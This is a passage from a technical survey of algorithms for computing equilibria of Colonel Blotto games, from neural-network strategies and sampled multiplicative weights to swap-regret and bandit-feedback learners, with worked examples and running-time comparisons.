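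In *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) propose a variant that keeps a fixed number of actions for each player, so memory use stays constant. The algorithm gradually adjusts these actions and the probabilities of playing them at the same time, and it does not need to solve the small game exactly at each step. It is designed for games with any number of players and continuous actions.

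### Neural networks that turn random numbers into allocations

The 2022 paper by Martin and Sandholm instead uses a neural network to generate allocations. It receives random numbers as input and outputs shares of the budget that add up to 1. New random numbers give a new allocation, so the network represents a mixed strategy without listing allocations or their probabilities. In the Blotto experiments, each network had two hidden layers of ten units, so a network that received two random numbers had fewer than 200 adjustable weights.

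Training uses only payoffs. The algorithm shifts all of a network's weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the payoffs. It moves the weights in the direction that gave the higher payoff, by an amount proportional to the difference. Both players' networks learn this way at the same time.

Martin and Sandholm tested the method on two players with equal, divisible budgets and three battlefields. A network with no random input, which always produces the same allocation, did badly. Adding one random number as input helped slightly. With two or more, the strategies came close to Gross and Wagner's solution over about 180 million training steps.

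A smooth function of one random number can only trace a curve through the two-dimensional triangle of possible allocations, which may explain the poor result. However, Weinstein's coupling shows that a strategy confined to a one-dimensional set of allocations can be an equilibrium, so one random number may be enough in principle. The poor result may instead reflect how hard it is for a small network to learn such a strategy.

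The accuracy figures for this experiment are less reliable than those for the small discrete games because Martin and Sandholm estimated NashConv using deviations to only 231 allocations, obtained by dividing the budget into twentieths. A player might gain more from an allocation between these points, so the estimate can be too low. The comparison with Gross and Wagner's solution is a useful additional check, but it is possible only because mathematicians had already solved this case.

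A neural network can also learn a strategy for many related games at once. In a second experiment, the two budgets were random and both players saw them before choosing, so the networks had to adjust their allocations to the budgets, whereas a list of allocations from the double oracle method applies to only one pair of budgets.

More recent work applies larger networks to more complicated versions of the game. *HGFormer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to train a transformer for a two-stage Blotto game. Transformers are the type of neural network behind modern language models.

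## 2022: learning by sampling allocations without listing them

When both players in a two-player constant-sum game learn with low regret, their average play is an approximate equilibrium, so finding one doesn't require solving a linear program. The standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. It keeps a separate weight for every allocation, and Blotto has too many allocations to store these weights explicitly. In 2022, Beaglehole and colleagues found a way to draw allocations with the right probabilities while storing only a small table.

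### Why few rounds are enough

After each round, multiplicative weights charges every allocation a loss, which is the total value of the battlefields minus what that allocation would have earned against the opponents' actual play. (The player therefore has to see the opponents' allocations, a requirement that later algorithms relax.) Let L(a) be the total loss of allocation a so far. In the next round, the player draws a with probability proportional to

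β^L(a),

where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. All allocations start out equally likely, and those with smaller losses gradually take over.

A short argument shows why this takes so few rounds. Scale the payoffs so that the loss in any round lies between 0 and 1, and write β = e^(−η). Let W be the sum of all N weights, which starts at N. If the player's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies W by at most 1 − ηℓ + η², which is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²). After T rounds, with A as the player's total expected loss,

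W ≤ N · e^(−ηA + η²T).

But W is at least as large as the weight of the best single allocation, which is e^(−ηB) if B is that allocation's total loss. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT.

The left side is the expected regret. With η = √(ln N / T), the right side is 2√(T ln N), so the average regret per round is at most 2√(ln N / T).

With a hundred soldiers and ten battlefields (ln N ≈ 29), the average regret falls to a tenth of the payoff range after about 11,600 rounds and to a hundredth after about 1.16 million. Squaring the number of allocations would only double the number of rounds needed.

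Sampling adds two small errors. Players draw single allocations, so luck also affects the regret. Under the bound that Beaglehole and colleagues use, keeping the chance of failure to 1 per cent makes the run in this example about 30 per cent longer. The sampling probabilities can also be slightly wrong. If they differ from the correct ones in each round by at most δ in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event), the average regret rises by at most about δ times the maximum payoff. The algorithm can therefore sample approximately, which matters for very large armies.

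### Drawing one battlefield at a time

Losses in Blotto are additive, like payoffs. Let L_h(i) be the total loss so far from sending i soldiers to battlefield h, and let w_h(i) = β^L_h(i). The weight of an allocation is then a product:

β^L(a) = w₁(a₁) · w₂(a₂) ⋯ w_k(a_k).

The player needs to store only the k(n+1) factors, which is 1,010 numbers in the example, and can update them after each round by adding the new losses.

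Sampling also requires the total weight, which is a sum over all allocations. Let f_h(m) be the total weight of all the ways to divide m soldiers among the first h battlefields. If i of them go to battlefield h, the other m − i must go to the battlefields before it, so

f_h(m) = Σᵢ w_h(i) · f_(h−1)(m − i), summed over i from 0 to m.

The recursion starts from f₁(m) = w₁(m). It has the same form as the 2016 best-response calculation, with sums in place of maxima and products in place of sums. Physicists call this kind of total a partition function.

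The table of totals also tells the player how to draw an allocation. The last battlefield receives i soldiers with probability

w_k(i) · f_(k−1)(n − i) / f_k(n),

because the numerator is the combined weight of all allocations that send i soldiers there. The player draws this number, subtracts it from the budget, and repeats the step for battlefield k − 1, and so on. The probabilities multiply together to give exactly β^L(a)/f_k(n) for the finished allocation. (The formulas in the paper begin with the first battlefield. Since its table covers the first h battlefields, starting from the last one is the order that fits.)

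Suppose a player has three soldiers and three battlefields worth 1 each, and the opponent has just played (1, 1, 1). Under equal splitting, sending 0, 1, 2 or 3 soldiers to a battlefield earns 0, 1/2, 1 or 1, so the losses are 1, 1/2, 0 and 0. With β = 1/4, the weights on every battlefield are 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 1. (This β is far too aggressive for real use, but it keeps the fractions simple. With η = 0.05, about right for the 11,600-round run above, β would be 0.95.)

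| Soldiers m | f₁(m) | f₂(m) | f₃(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/32 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/2 | 17/16 |

The last entry is 1/4 · 3/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 + 1 · 1/4 + 1 · 1/16 = 17/16. This game has only ten allocations, so the total can be checked by hand. The allocation (1, 1, 1) has weight 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8. Each of the six orderings of (0, 1, 2) also has weight 1/8, and each of the three orderings of (0, 0, 3) has weight 1/16. The weights sum to 7/8 + 3/16 = 17/16, which matches the table.

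To draw an allocation, the player starts with the third battlefield, where the four terms of that sum give probabilities of 6/17, 6/17, 4/17 and 1/17 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 soldiers. Suppose the player draws 1. Two soldiers are left for the first two battlefields, and f₂(2) = 3/4 is the sum of three equal terms, so the second battlefield receives 0, 1 or 2 soldiers with probability 1/3 each. If it receives 2, none remain for the first battlefield and the allocation is (0, 2, 1). The probability of this allocation is 6/17 · 1/3 = 2/17, which equals its weight, 1/8, divided by the total weight, 17/16.

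If the opponent plays (0, 1, 2) in the next round, the three battlefields get different weights and the total falls to 35/256. The most likely allocation is now (1, 2, 0), which would have earned 1.5 in the first round and 2 in the second. Its probability rises from 2/17 (about 12 per cent) to 8/35 (about 23 per cent).

For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, filling the table takes about 50,000 multiplications per round, so a run of 1.16 million rounds takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ multiplications per player, or roughly a minute at a billion per second. Each column is a convolution, so the fast Fourier transform can reduce the time per round from about n²k to nk log n.

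By the end of such a run, weights can be as small as e^(−5,800), far below what ordinary floating-point numbers can represent. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest storing each weight as a few significant digits and a separate exponent. This is safe for the plain recursion, which only adds and multiplies positive numbers. The Fourier transform also subtracts, which can destroy the accuracy of very small values, so they recommend going back to the plain sum if that happens.

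### Armies too large for a table

The table has a row for every number of soldiers, so it grows with n. Beaglehole and colleagues remove most of this dependence too. Richard Lipton and Neal Young had given them reason to think this was possible by showing in 1994 that large zero-sum games have approximate equilibria that mix only about log N actions.

The method relies on f_h(m) never falling as m grows. Any division of m soldiers becomes a division of m + 1 by adding one to the first battlefield, and an extra soldier never increases the loss. A staircase function can therefore approximate f_h. It starts at m = 0 and keeps the same value until f_h(m) has grown by more than a factor of 1 + δ, then begins a new step. The number of steps depends on δ and on the ratio between the largest and smallest values of f_h, but not on the range of m. A function that rises from 1 to a million needs at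 most about 1,400 steps for 1 per cent accuracy, whether m goes up to a thousand or a trillion. Binary search finds the end of each step with about log n evaluations.

The algorithm must also evaluate the recursion without adding up n terms. The weights w_h are also staircases, because each past round adds only one or two jumps, at the number of soldiers needed to tie or beat the opposition. The algorithm stores running totals of the previous staircase, f_(h−1), so the sum over a stretch where w_h is constant is that constant times the difference between two running totals. Approximating each column introduces a new error, so the algorithm limits the error in each of the k columns to about δ/(4k), which keeps the combined error below δ.

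To draw a number of soldiers, the player now picks a step with probability proportional to its total weight, then picks a number uniformly at random within that step.

With L as the maximum payoff, the paper gives two running times for an ε-Nash equilibrium of the two-player constant-sum game. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, they are

n k² L² / ε² with the exact table, and k⁴ log⁴(n) · L⁷ / ε⁶ with staircases.

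The second bound is polynomial in the number of digits of n, so this algorithm improves on pseudo-polynomial time. The paper's summary table treats ε and L as constants and lists the bound as k⁴ log⁴(n), next to n¹³k¹⁴ for the exact algorithm of 2016. But if k battlefields are worth 1 each, L is k, and the bound for a fixed absolute error becomes k¹¹ log⁴(n)/ε⁶. A fixed absolute error is a stricter requirement as the total value grows. If ε is a share of the total, the payoffs can be scaled to add up to 1, and the factor k⁴ returns. In both cases, halving the error multiplies the bound by 64, compared with 4 for the exact table.

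Staircases are better than the exact table only for enormous armies. Their per-round bound is better once n exceeds roughly T² log T, where T is the number of rounds. For ten battlefields and an error of a tenth of the total value, that means tens of billions of soldiers, ignoring constants. Armies can be that large if each soldier represents one cent of a large advertising budget, but the exact table is the better choice for almost every game in the earlier sections.

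The same recursion covers several variants. A cap on the number of soldiers at a battlefield sets some weights to zero. In a dice game, where each player distributes a fixed number of dots over the faces of a die and the highest roll wins, the faces act as battlefields. With c types of soldier, the table needs about (n+1)^c entries per battlefield, and the time per round grows as n^(2c) · k, the same growth as in the flow program. The logarithmic dependence on n is lost.

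### Why small random changes work badly

A more common way to sample from a huge set is to use a Markov chain, which starts from some allocation and keeps making small random changes. The probabilities of these changes are chosen so that, in the long run, the chain visits each allocation in proportion to its weight. This avoids computing the total weight. For other games, Beaglehole and colleagues use a chain called Glauber dynamics, which at each step removes one element of the current action and draws a replacement.

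In Blotto, a chain cannot change the number of soldiers on just one battlefield, because the budget and the other battlefields determine that number. It has to redivide the soldiers on at least two battlefields, and even then it can have trouble reaching better allocations. Suppose a player has 12 soldiers and the opponent, who has 9, keeps playing (3, 3, 3). The allocation (4, 4, 4) wins all three battlefields, and after many rounds it has almost all the weight. The allocation (6, 6, 0) wins two, and a chain there cannot improve on that by redividing the soldiers on any two battlefields. For instance, battlefields 1 and 3 have 6 soldiers between them, but winning both takes 8.

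The chain can still get there by first making a change that gains nothing, such as moving to (4, 6, 2). With more battlefields, it needs a longer run of these lucky changes. Beaglehole and colleagues describe the general case of a player who has k more soldiers than the opponent and could win every battlefield by one soldier, but only by coordinating all of them. In their simulations, Glauber dynamics seemed to approach the right distribution very slowly even for small n and k. They leave open whether a chain that makes larger, coordinated changes could do better.

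The advantage is reversed in certain congestion games, where players choose resources and want to avoid crowded ones. The local chain is provably fast in these games, but computing the total weight exactly can be as hard as the hardest counting problems, which makes a table like the one for Blotto impractical.

### Three or more players

The learning algorithm can also be run on games with more than two players or without a constant sum. To update the weights for a battlefield, a player needs only the largest number of soldiers any opponent sent there and, if tied players split the battlefield's value equally, how many opponents sent that number. Budgets and battlefield values can differ between players. The algorithm also avoids the problems that correlation causes when working with marginals, because it computes each round's losses from actual allocations. Running it for all p players takes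 about p times as much computation as running it for one.

The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which Beaglehole and colleagues were the first to compute for multiplayer Blotto. In two-player constant-sum games, it yields an approximate Nash equilibrium, but with three players it can be much worse than a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose three players have one soldier each. Battlefields A and B are worth 1, and battlefield C is worth nothing. If tied players split a battlefield's value equally, the payoffs always add up to 2. Whatever the others do, a player earns at least 1/3 more by sending the soldier to A than to C.

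Now let a coordinator draw from the following distribution:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two players at A, one at B (three arrangements) | 2/13 each |
| Two players at B, one at A (three arrangements) | 2/13 each |
| All three players at C | 1/13 |

By symmetry, each player earns 2/3 on average. Consider a player who commits to A in advance. In the first six outcomes, the other two players are at different battlefields two thirds of the time, both at A one sixth of the time, and both at B one sixth of the time. The player then earns 1/2, 2/3 and 1 respectively, for an average of 11/18. When the others are at C, the player wins A alone and takes a third of the empty B, earning 4/3. The overall average is

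12/13 · 11/18 + 1/13 · 4/3 = 2/3,

so committing to A gains nothing. Committing to B is the same by symmetry, and committing to C is worse. The distribution is therefore an exact CCE, even though all three players throw away their soldiers once in every 13 draws.

No Nash equilibrium uses C. The CCE permits it because the coordinator benefits the players in the other outcomes by keeping them from crowding onto one battlefield. A player who commits in advance avoids the bad recommendation but also loses that benefit.

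Multiplicative weights would not converge to this distribution. The loss from C exceeds the loss from A by at least 1/3 in every round, so the weight of C relative to A shrinks exponentially. This result depends on the particular algorithm and on C being worse than A in every round. Low regret alone would not rule out the distribution, because it guarantees only a CCE and this distribution is one.

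### Deviating after the draw

The natural repair is correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each player learns their own allocation before deciding whether to follow it. A deviation is then a rule φ that assigns a replacement to every allocation, and a distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if

E(uᵢ(a)) ≥ E(uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)) − ε for every player i and every rule φ.

The distribution in the table fails for small ε because a player who goes to A when told to go to C, and otherwise obeys, gains 1/13 · (4/3 − 2/3) = 2/39, or about 0.05. Removing the last outcome and making the other six equally likely gives an exact correlated equilibrium. A player told to go to A then expects 2/3 there and only 5/9 at B. This distribution is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices depend on one another.

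Beaglehole and colleagues left open whether some version of multiplicative weights converges to correlated equilibrium while remaining easy to sample, and whether it could do so with an error that shrinks as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors.

The matching goal for a learner is low swap regret. Swap regret is how much higher the player's total payoff would have been under the best replacement rule φ over the same rounds. If every player has average swap regret of at most ε, the average of their joint strategies over the rounds is an ε-correlated equilibrium. The older algorithms needed at least about N/ε² rounds for this, which is infeasible when N is in the trillions.

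Two teams independently found a much faster method in 2023. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, showed how to turn any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. Peng and Rubinstein, in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, gave nearly the same construction for multiplicative weights. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds grows only as a power of log N.

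The method runs several copies of the learner at different speeds. With three copies and 1,000 rounds, for example, the fast copy updates after every round and restarts every 10 rounds. The middle copy updates every 10 rounds, using the average payoffs over those rounds, and restarts every 100. The slow copy updates every 100 rounds and never restarts. In each round, the player picks one of the three copies at random and follows it.

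To see why this works, let S₀ be the average payoff from the best single allocation over all 1,000 rounds. Let S₁ be the average from choosing the best allocation separately for each block of 100 rounds, S₂ for each block of 10, and S₃ for each round. The slow copy has low ordinary regret, so it earns at least S₀ − ε. It also keeps the same mixed strategy throughout each block of 100 rounds, so replacing its allocations cannot raise its payoff above S₁. Its swap regret is therefore at most S₁ − S₀ + ε. The same reasoning gives S₂ − S₁ + ε for the middle copy and S₃ − S₂ + ε for the fast one. Averaging the three, most terms cancel:

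swap regret ≤ (S₃ − S₀)/3 + ε.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/3 + ε, and with d copies it is at most 1/d + ε. If each copy needs M updates to reach ordinary regret ε, the procedure takes M^d rounds. The number of allocations affects the number of rounds only through M.

### Does this settle the question for Blotto?

Neither paper lists Blotto among its applications, but their approach can be applied to it. Dagan and colleagues point out that their reduction is efficient for exponentially large action sets whenever an efficient algorithm for ordinary regret exists. Peng and Rubinstein do this for extensive-form games, such as poker, in which players move in turn. A strategy in such a game specifies a move for every situation, so the number of strategies is exponential, but they show how to sample from the multiplicative weights distribution in polynomial time. For Blotto,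 the table of totals makes the same kind of sampling possible. Averages of additive losses are still additive, so each copy can keep its own k(n+1) weights and draw allocations one battlefield at a time.

The players have to record the weights from each round, because the fast guarantee applies to their mixed strategies. If they recorded one drawn allocation per round instead, they would lose the guarantee. With far more allocations than rounds, a player might never draw the same allocation twice. A rule φ could then replace each recorded allocation with the best response to what the opponents played in that round, and the swap regret would be huge. To use the stored weights, a coordinator picks a round at random and draws each player's allocation from that round's mixed strategy. The learners' losses should likewise be averages over the opponents' mixed strategies. The learners can calculate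 these averages from marginals or estimate them by drawing many allocations, as Peng and Rubinstein do.

So the first half of the open question has a positive answer for any fixed ε: several players can reach an ε-correlated equilibrium of Blotto in time polynomial in n and k. The second half does not, since these methods are much slower than an error of 1/T would require. Peng and Rubinstein's bound on the number of rounds is

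(16 ln N / ε²)^(2/ε).

For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields and ε = 0.5 (half the payoff range), this is about 1.2 × 10¹³ rounds. For ε = 0.1, it is more than 10⁹³ rounds. An ordinary CCE with an error of 0.1 takes about 11,600 rounds by the earlier bound.

Better analysis of the same idea cannot remove this growth entirely, because both papers prove lower bounds. Dagan and colleagues show that a general-purpose learner needs either nearly N/ε² rounds or a number of rounds exponential in some power of 1/ε. These bounds apply to the worst possible sequence of payoffs, so they do not rule out a faster way to compute a correlated equilibrium of a Blotto game whose budgets and values are known.

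## 2022 to 2025: faster learning, and learning from observed payoffs alone

Multiplicative weights can find an approximate equilibrium of Blotto while storing only a small table, but its average regret after T rounds shrinks only as 1/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. It also needs full-information feedback, so after each round a player must be able to work out what every allocation would have earned.

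In a simulation, the program knows everyone's allocations and can supply this information. A firm that divides an advertising budget among cities usually learns less. It may find out what each city earned under the division it chose, which is semi-bandit feedback, or only the total, which is bandit feedback. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose player learns only what the pulled lever pays.)

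In 2025, Kontogiannis and colleagues gave algorithms for all three kinds of feedback. They treat Blotto as one of the polyhedral games, a broad class in which each action is a list of zeros and ones.

### Allocations as zeros and ones

In a polyhedral game, each action is a list v of d zeros and ones, with at most m ones. Each position j has a loss ℓ(j), which may depend on the other players' actions. The loss of an action is the sum of ℓ(j) over the positions where v has a one, so it is linear in v. Choosing a route through a road network is an example, with one position for each road and a one for each road on the route.

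For Blotto, each battlefield gets a block of n + 1 positions, one for each number of soldiers from 0 to n. The player puts a one at the number sent there and zeros elsewhere. With three soldiers and three battlefields, the allocation (0, 2, 1) becomes

1000 0010 0100.

In general, m = k and d = k(n+1). If the battlefields are worth 1 each and the opponent plays (1, 1, 1), the losses in each block are 1, 1/2, 0 and 0. The total loss for the allocation above is then 1 + 0 + 1/2 = 3/2. If a player randomises, the average of v gives the marginals.

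Earlier learning algorithms for Blotto used a longer list, with one position for each edge of the layered graph. For a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields, that list has 51,510 positions, while the shorter one has 1,010. The difference matters most under bandit feedback, where the algorithm works with a table of all pairs of positions. This table has about 2.7 billion entries for the longer list and about a million for the shorter one.

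The shorter list also has a disadvantage, because many standard bandit methods require a small set of linear inequalities that describes the possible marginals, and nobody knows one. Kontogiannis and colleagues avoid the inequalities by summing over all allocations directly.

### A sum over all actions

The tool for this is a function called a kernel. For two lists x and y of d numbers each,

K(x, y) = Σᵥ Πⱼ x(j) y(j),

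where the sum runs over all actions v and the product over the positions where v has a one. Eiji Takimoto and Manfred Warmuth used such sums for paths in 2003. Gabriele Farina and colleagues extended the idea to polyhedral games in 2022, in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*.

Let C(j) = β^(total loss so far at position j). In multiplicative weights, an action's weight is the product of C(j) over the positions j where the action has a one. The total weight of all actions is therefore K(C, **1**), where **1** is a list of ones.

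Changing one entry of the second list to zero removes every action that uses that position. Writing ēⱼ for a list with a zero at position j and ones elsewhere, the probability that the player's action uses position j is

Pr(v(j) = 1) = 1 − K(C, ēⱼ) / K(C, **1**).

Evaluating the kernel d + 1 times therefore gives all the marginals exactly.

In the small game from the previous section, with three soldiers, three battlefields and β = 1/4, suppose the opponent plays (1, 1, 1). The weights for sending zero, one, two or three soldiers to a battlefield are then 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 1, and the total weight of all allocations is 17/16. Allocations that send one soldier to the third battlefield have a combined weight of 6/16, so removing them leaves 11/16. The probability of sending one soldier there is therefore 1 − 11/17 = 6/17, the same as before.

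The kernel is useful only if there is a quick way to evaluate it, and this depends on the game. For spanning trees, a determinant gives the sum. For Blotto, Kontogiannis and colleagues use a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients hold the required totals:

P(z) = Πₕ [wₕ(0) + wₕ(1) z + wₕ(2) z² + … + wₕ(n) zⁿ],

where wₕ(s) is the weight of sending s soldiers to battlefield h. Multiplying out the brackets takes one term from each, and the exponents of z add up to the number of soldiers used. The coefficient of zⁿ therefore collects the weights of exactly those allocations that use n soldiers. In the small game, P(z) is (1/4 + z/2 + z² + z³)³, and the coefficient of z³ is 17/16.

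Multiplying the brackets one at a time and dropping powers above zⁿ is the same calculation as filling in the table of totals from 2022. The new part is a fast way to get the marginals. The algorithm keeps running products forward from the first battlefield and backward from the last. To find the marginal for battlefield h, it multiplies the product of the brackets before h by the product of those after h. The coefficient of zⁿ⁻ˢ in the result, times wₕ(s), is the total weight of allocations that send s soldiers to h.

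With fast Fourier transforms, computing all d marginals takes time of order nk log n, the same order as computing the total weight alone. Evaluating each kernel separately would take about n²k² log n.

### Counting the latest loss twice

Exact marginals allow players to use a faster version of multiplicative weights, called optimistic because it bets that the next round will resemble the last one. It replaces the total loss so far with

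ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ₋₁,

so the latest loss counts twice. The extra term is a forecast of the loss in round t.

For ordinary multiplicative weights, the regret was at most (ln N)/η + ηT, where η is the learning rate. The second term charges η for every round. Under the optimistic rule, the charge is roughly η times the square of the change in losses since the previous round. If all p players use the rule, their probabilities move by at most about η per round, so each player's losses move by at most about (p−1)η. The bound becomes roughly

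(ln N)/η + (p−1)²η³T.

Setting η to about T^(−1/4) gives regret of order T^(1/4) instead of T^(1/2). In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich used a finer analysis to show that the regret grows only as a power of log T. The average regret then falls as 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about twice as many rounds.

This argument requires the losses to change slowly, and they don't if players draw a single allocation each round. An opponent might send 40 soldiers to a battlefield in one round and none in the next, even though the underlying mixed strategy has barely changed. Players must therefore use their average losses against the opponents' mixed strategies, calculated from the marginals. The marginals also have to be very accurate. An error of δ in the losses can add about δ to the regret in every round, so δ must shrink as 1/T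 to preserve the fast rate.

As in the swap-regret method of 2023, the record of play then consists of the players' mixed strategies, not their drawn allocations.

Kontogiannis and colleagues report that finding an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with p players takes time of order p·n·k³/ε. Beaglehole and colleagues had left open whether a 1/T rate is possible, and this result answers the question for CCEs but not for correlated equilibria. Kontogiannis and colleagues consider the most important open problem to be finding correlated equilibria of polyhedral games in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε.

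### Learning from the result on each battlefield

Under semi-bandit feedback, a player with 100 soldiers and ten battlefields sees ten losses per round, one for the number of soldiers sent to each battlefield. The player doesn't see the losses for the other 1,000 combinations of battlefield and number of soldiers, so it has to estimate them.

The usual method is to divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it. In the small game, the player sends all three soldiers to the third battlefield with probability 1/17, so the player could multiply the loss from doing so by 17 whenever it happens and record zero otherwise. These estimates are right on average. But a position with a tiny probability would get an enormous estimate on the rare occasions it came up, and a single such estimate could distort the weights for a long time.

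The algorithm limits these estimates with a technique that Gergely Neu introduced in 2015. It adds a small number γ to the probability, so the estimate for a position in use is

ℓ(j) / (Pr(v(j) = 1) + γ),

and the estimate for every other position is zero. With γ = 1/17, the loss in the example counts 8.5 times instead of 17. The estimates are now too low on average, especially for positions the player rarely uses. Since a lower loss means a higher weight, this bias makes the player try those positions more often, which is why Neu called the technique implicit exploration.

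The player still needs the probability of using each position. Summing the probabilities of all the allocations that use it would take far too long, but the kernel gives this probability directly.

To draw an allocation, the general procedure goes through the d positions in order and sets each to one or zero, given the earlier choices. In the small game, it could first choose 0 soldiers for the third battlefield with probability 6/17. If it did not, it would choose 1 soldier with probability 6/11, and so on. For Blotto, drawing the number for a whole battlefield at once is simpler, and Kontogiannis and colleagues use the 2022 sampling method to do this.

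The estimator does not use some of what a Blotto player can infer. A player who wins a battlefield with five soldiers knows that six would also have won, and one who loses with five knows that four would also have lost. In a 2020 paper, Vu and colleagues used side observations like these in a learning algorithm on the layered graph.

### Learning from the total alone

With bandit feedback, the player sees only L = ℓ·v, the sum of the losses on all k battlefields. The player can still estimate the loss at each position if its allocations vary enough from round to round, but it needs to know which positions tend to occur together in those allocations.

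For Blotto, this information is in a table Σ whose entry for positions j and j′ is the probability that an allocation uses both. In matrix notation, Σ is the average of vvᵀ, and the estimate of all the losses is

ℓ̂ = L Σ⁻¹ v.

Because L = vᵀℓ, the average of ℓ̂ is Σ⁻¹ times the average of vvᵀ, times ℓ. The average of vvᵀ is Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves ℓ. This estimator comes from GeometricHedge, an algorithm that Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade published in 2007. Before 2025, researchers knew how to run it efficiently for paths but not for most other action sets.

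Kontogiannis and colleagues calculate Σ by setting two entries of the kernel's second list to zero. If ēⱼⱼ′ is the list with zeros at both positions, then

Pr(v uses both j and j′) = 1 − [K(C, ēⱼ) + K(C, ēⱼ′) − K(C, ēⱼⱼ′)] / K(C, **1**).

For example, let j stand for sending one soldier to the third battlefield and j′ for sending two to the second. In the small game, the kernels are 11/16 without j, 13/16 without j′, and 9/16 without either. The formula gives 1 − (11 + 13 − 9)/17 = 2/17, which matches the probability of (0, 2, 1), the only allocation that uses both j and j′.

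Evaluating each pair separately would take about n³k³ log n steps. The algorithm instead calculates products for all intervals of consecutive battlefields. For any two battlefields, it combines the products for those before, between and after them. This fills the whole table in about n²k² steps, or about one per entry. Inverting the table is the slowest part of each round and takes about d^ω steps, where ω ≈ 2.37 is the best known exponent for matrix multiplication. The methods that achieve this exponent are impractical, and ordinary elimination takes about d³ steps, or a billion for a hundred soldiers on ten battlefields.

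The paper's argument has a gap. It assumes that the allocations, written as lists, span all d dimensions, so that Σ has an inverse. In Blotto they do not, because every block contains exactly one 1 and the soldiers always add up to n. With a hundred soldiers and ten battlefields, the lists span at most 1,000 of the 1,010 dimensions. A standard remedy is to replace the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ only within the dimensions that the allocations span. The estimated loss of every allocation is then still correct on average, and the rest of the analysis seems to carry over.

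The player also has to keep exploring, because the estimates become unreliable if some kinds of allocation rarely appear. With probability γ, the algorithm ignores the weights and picks an allocation from a fixed set called a barycentric spanner. Every allocation is a linear combination of the set's members with coefficients between −2 and 2, so the player can estimate any allocation's loss from the members' losses without greatly magnifying the errors. The best-response dynamic program can find such a set before play begins, in time of order n⁴k³ log(nk).

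### Opponents who react

Most bandit research bounds expected regret, which averages over the player's random draws. This is enough against an opponent who fixes all the losses in advance, but not when several players learn at the same time. Their later choices depend on one another's earlier draws, so the best fixed allocation in hindsight can also depend on those draws.

Suppose a player's first draw influences how the opponents play from then on. In half of all runs, allocation A would have earned 0.1 more per round than the player did, and allocation B 0.1 less. In the other half, the reverse is true. Averaged over runs, each allocation earns the same as the player, so the expected regret against each is zero. But in every run, one of them would have earned 0.1 more per round, so the record of play from any single run is not an ε-CCE for any ε below 0.1.

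To guarantee an equilibrium, a regret bound must hold with high probability for the regret in the actual run, even when opponents react. According to Kontogiannis and colleagues, Vu and colleagues' 2019 and 2020 layered-graph algorithms have bounds only on expected regret, so they do not guarantee convergence to a CCE.

The bounds in the 2025 paper meet all these requirements. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they are

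m√(dT) for semi-bandit feedback, and d^(2/3) m^(4/3) T^(2/3) for bandit feedback,

when the loss at each position is at most 1. The semi-bandit bound is a factor of √m above the best possible expected regret.

With a hundred soldiers and ten battlefields worth 1 each, the constants in the semi-bandit proof imply that a player needs about 3 million rounds to guarantee an average regret of at most a tenth of the total value, with a 1 per cent chance of failure. Under full information, 11,600 rounds were enough. Each round takes about 150,000 multiplications without Fourier transforms, so at a billion multiplications per second the run would take about eight minutes per player. Reducing the average regret to a hundredth of the total value would take about 13 hours.

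The bandit bound is much weaker. It applies only if T is at least 8d²m, which is about 82 million rounds in this example. At that point, the algorithm spends half its rounds exploring, and the bound on average regret, ignoring constants and logarithms, is half the total value. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the total value takes about 10¹⁰ rounds, and reducing it to a hundredth takes about 10¹³.

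### What the running times mean

The next table compares running times for computing an ε-CCE, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each battlefield is worth 1. The last two columns give the number of steps for two players with a hundred soldiers each and ten battlefields, when ε is a tenth or a hundredth of the total value.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Running time | Error of a tenth | Error of a hundredth |
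|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Full information | nk⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Kontogiannis and colleagues | Full information | p·n·k³/ε | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁶ |
| Kontogiannis and colleagues | Semi-bandit | n²k⁴/ε² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| Kontogiannis and colleagues | Bandit | n^(2+ω) k^(6+ω)/ε³ | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| Zimmert and Lattimore | Bandit | n¹⁸k¹¹/ε² | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁹ |

The numbers in the table come from proofs, and Kontogiannis and colleagues report no experiments. The omitted factors can be large. For the algorithm of Beaglehole and colleagues, the direct count in the previous section was about 6 × 10¹⁰ multiplications for an error of 0.01, which is 600 times the figure in the table. The table is therefore more useful for comparing algorithms than for predicting their running times.

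Semi-bandit learning appears practical for a game of this size, but bandit learning does not. At a billion steps per second, the 10¹⁷ steps for bandit learning would take about three years, and 10²⁰ would take about three thousand. With ordinary matrix inversion, these step counts rise to 10¹⁹ and 10²².

Julian Zimmert and Tor Lattimore published their general bandit algorithm in 2022. Kontogiannis and colleagues applied it to the layered graph. They estimate that its regret grows as √T, which is slower than T^(2/3), but depends so heavily on the number of positions that the algorithm would only have an advantage for errors smaller than about 10⁻³⁰.

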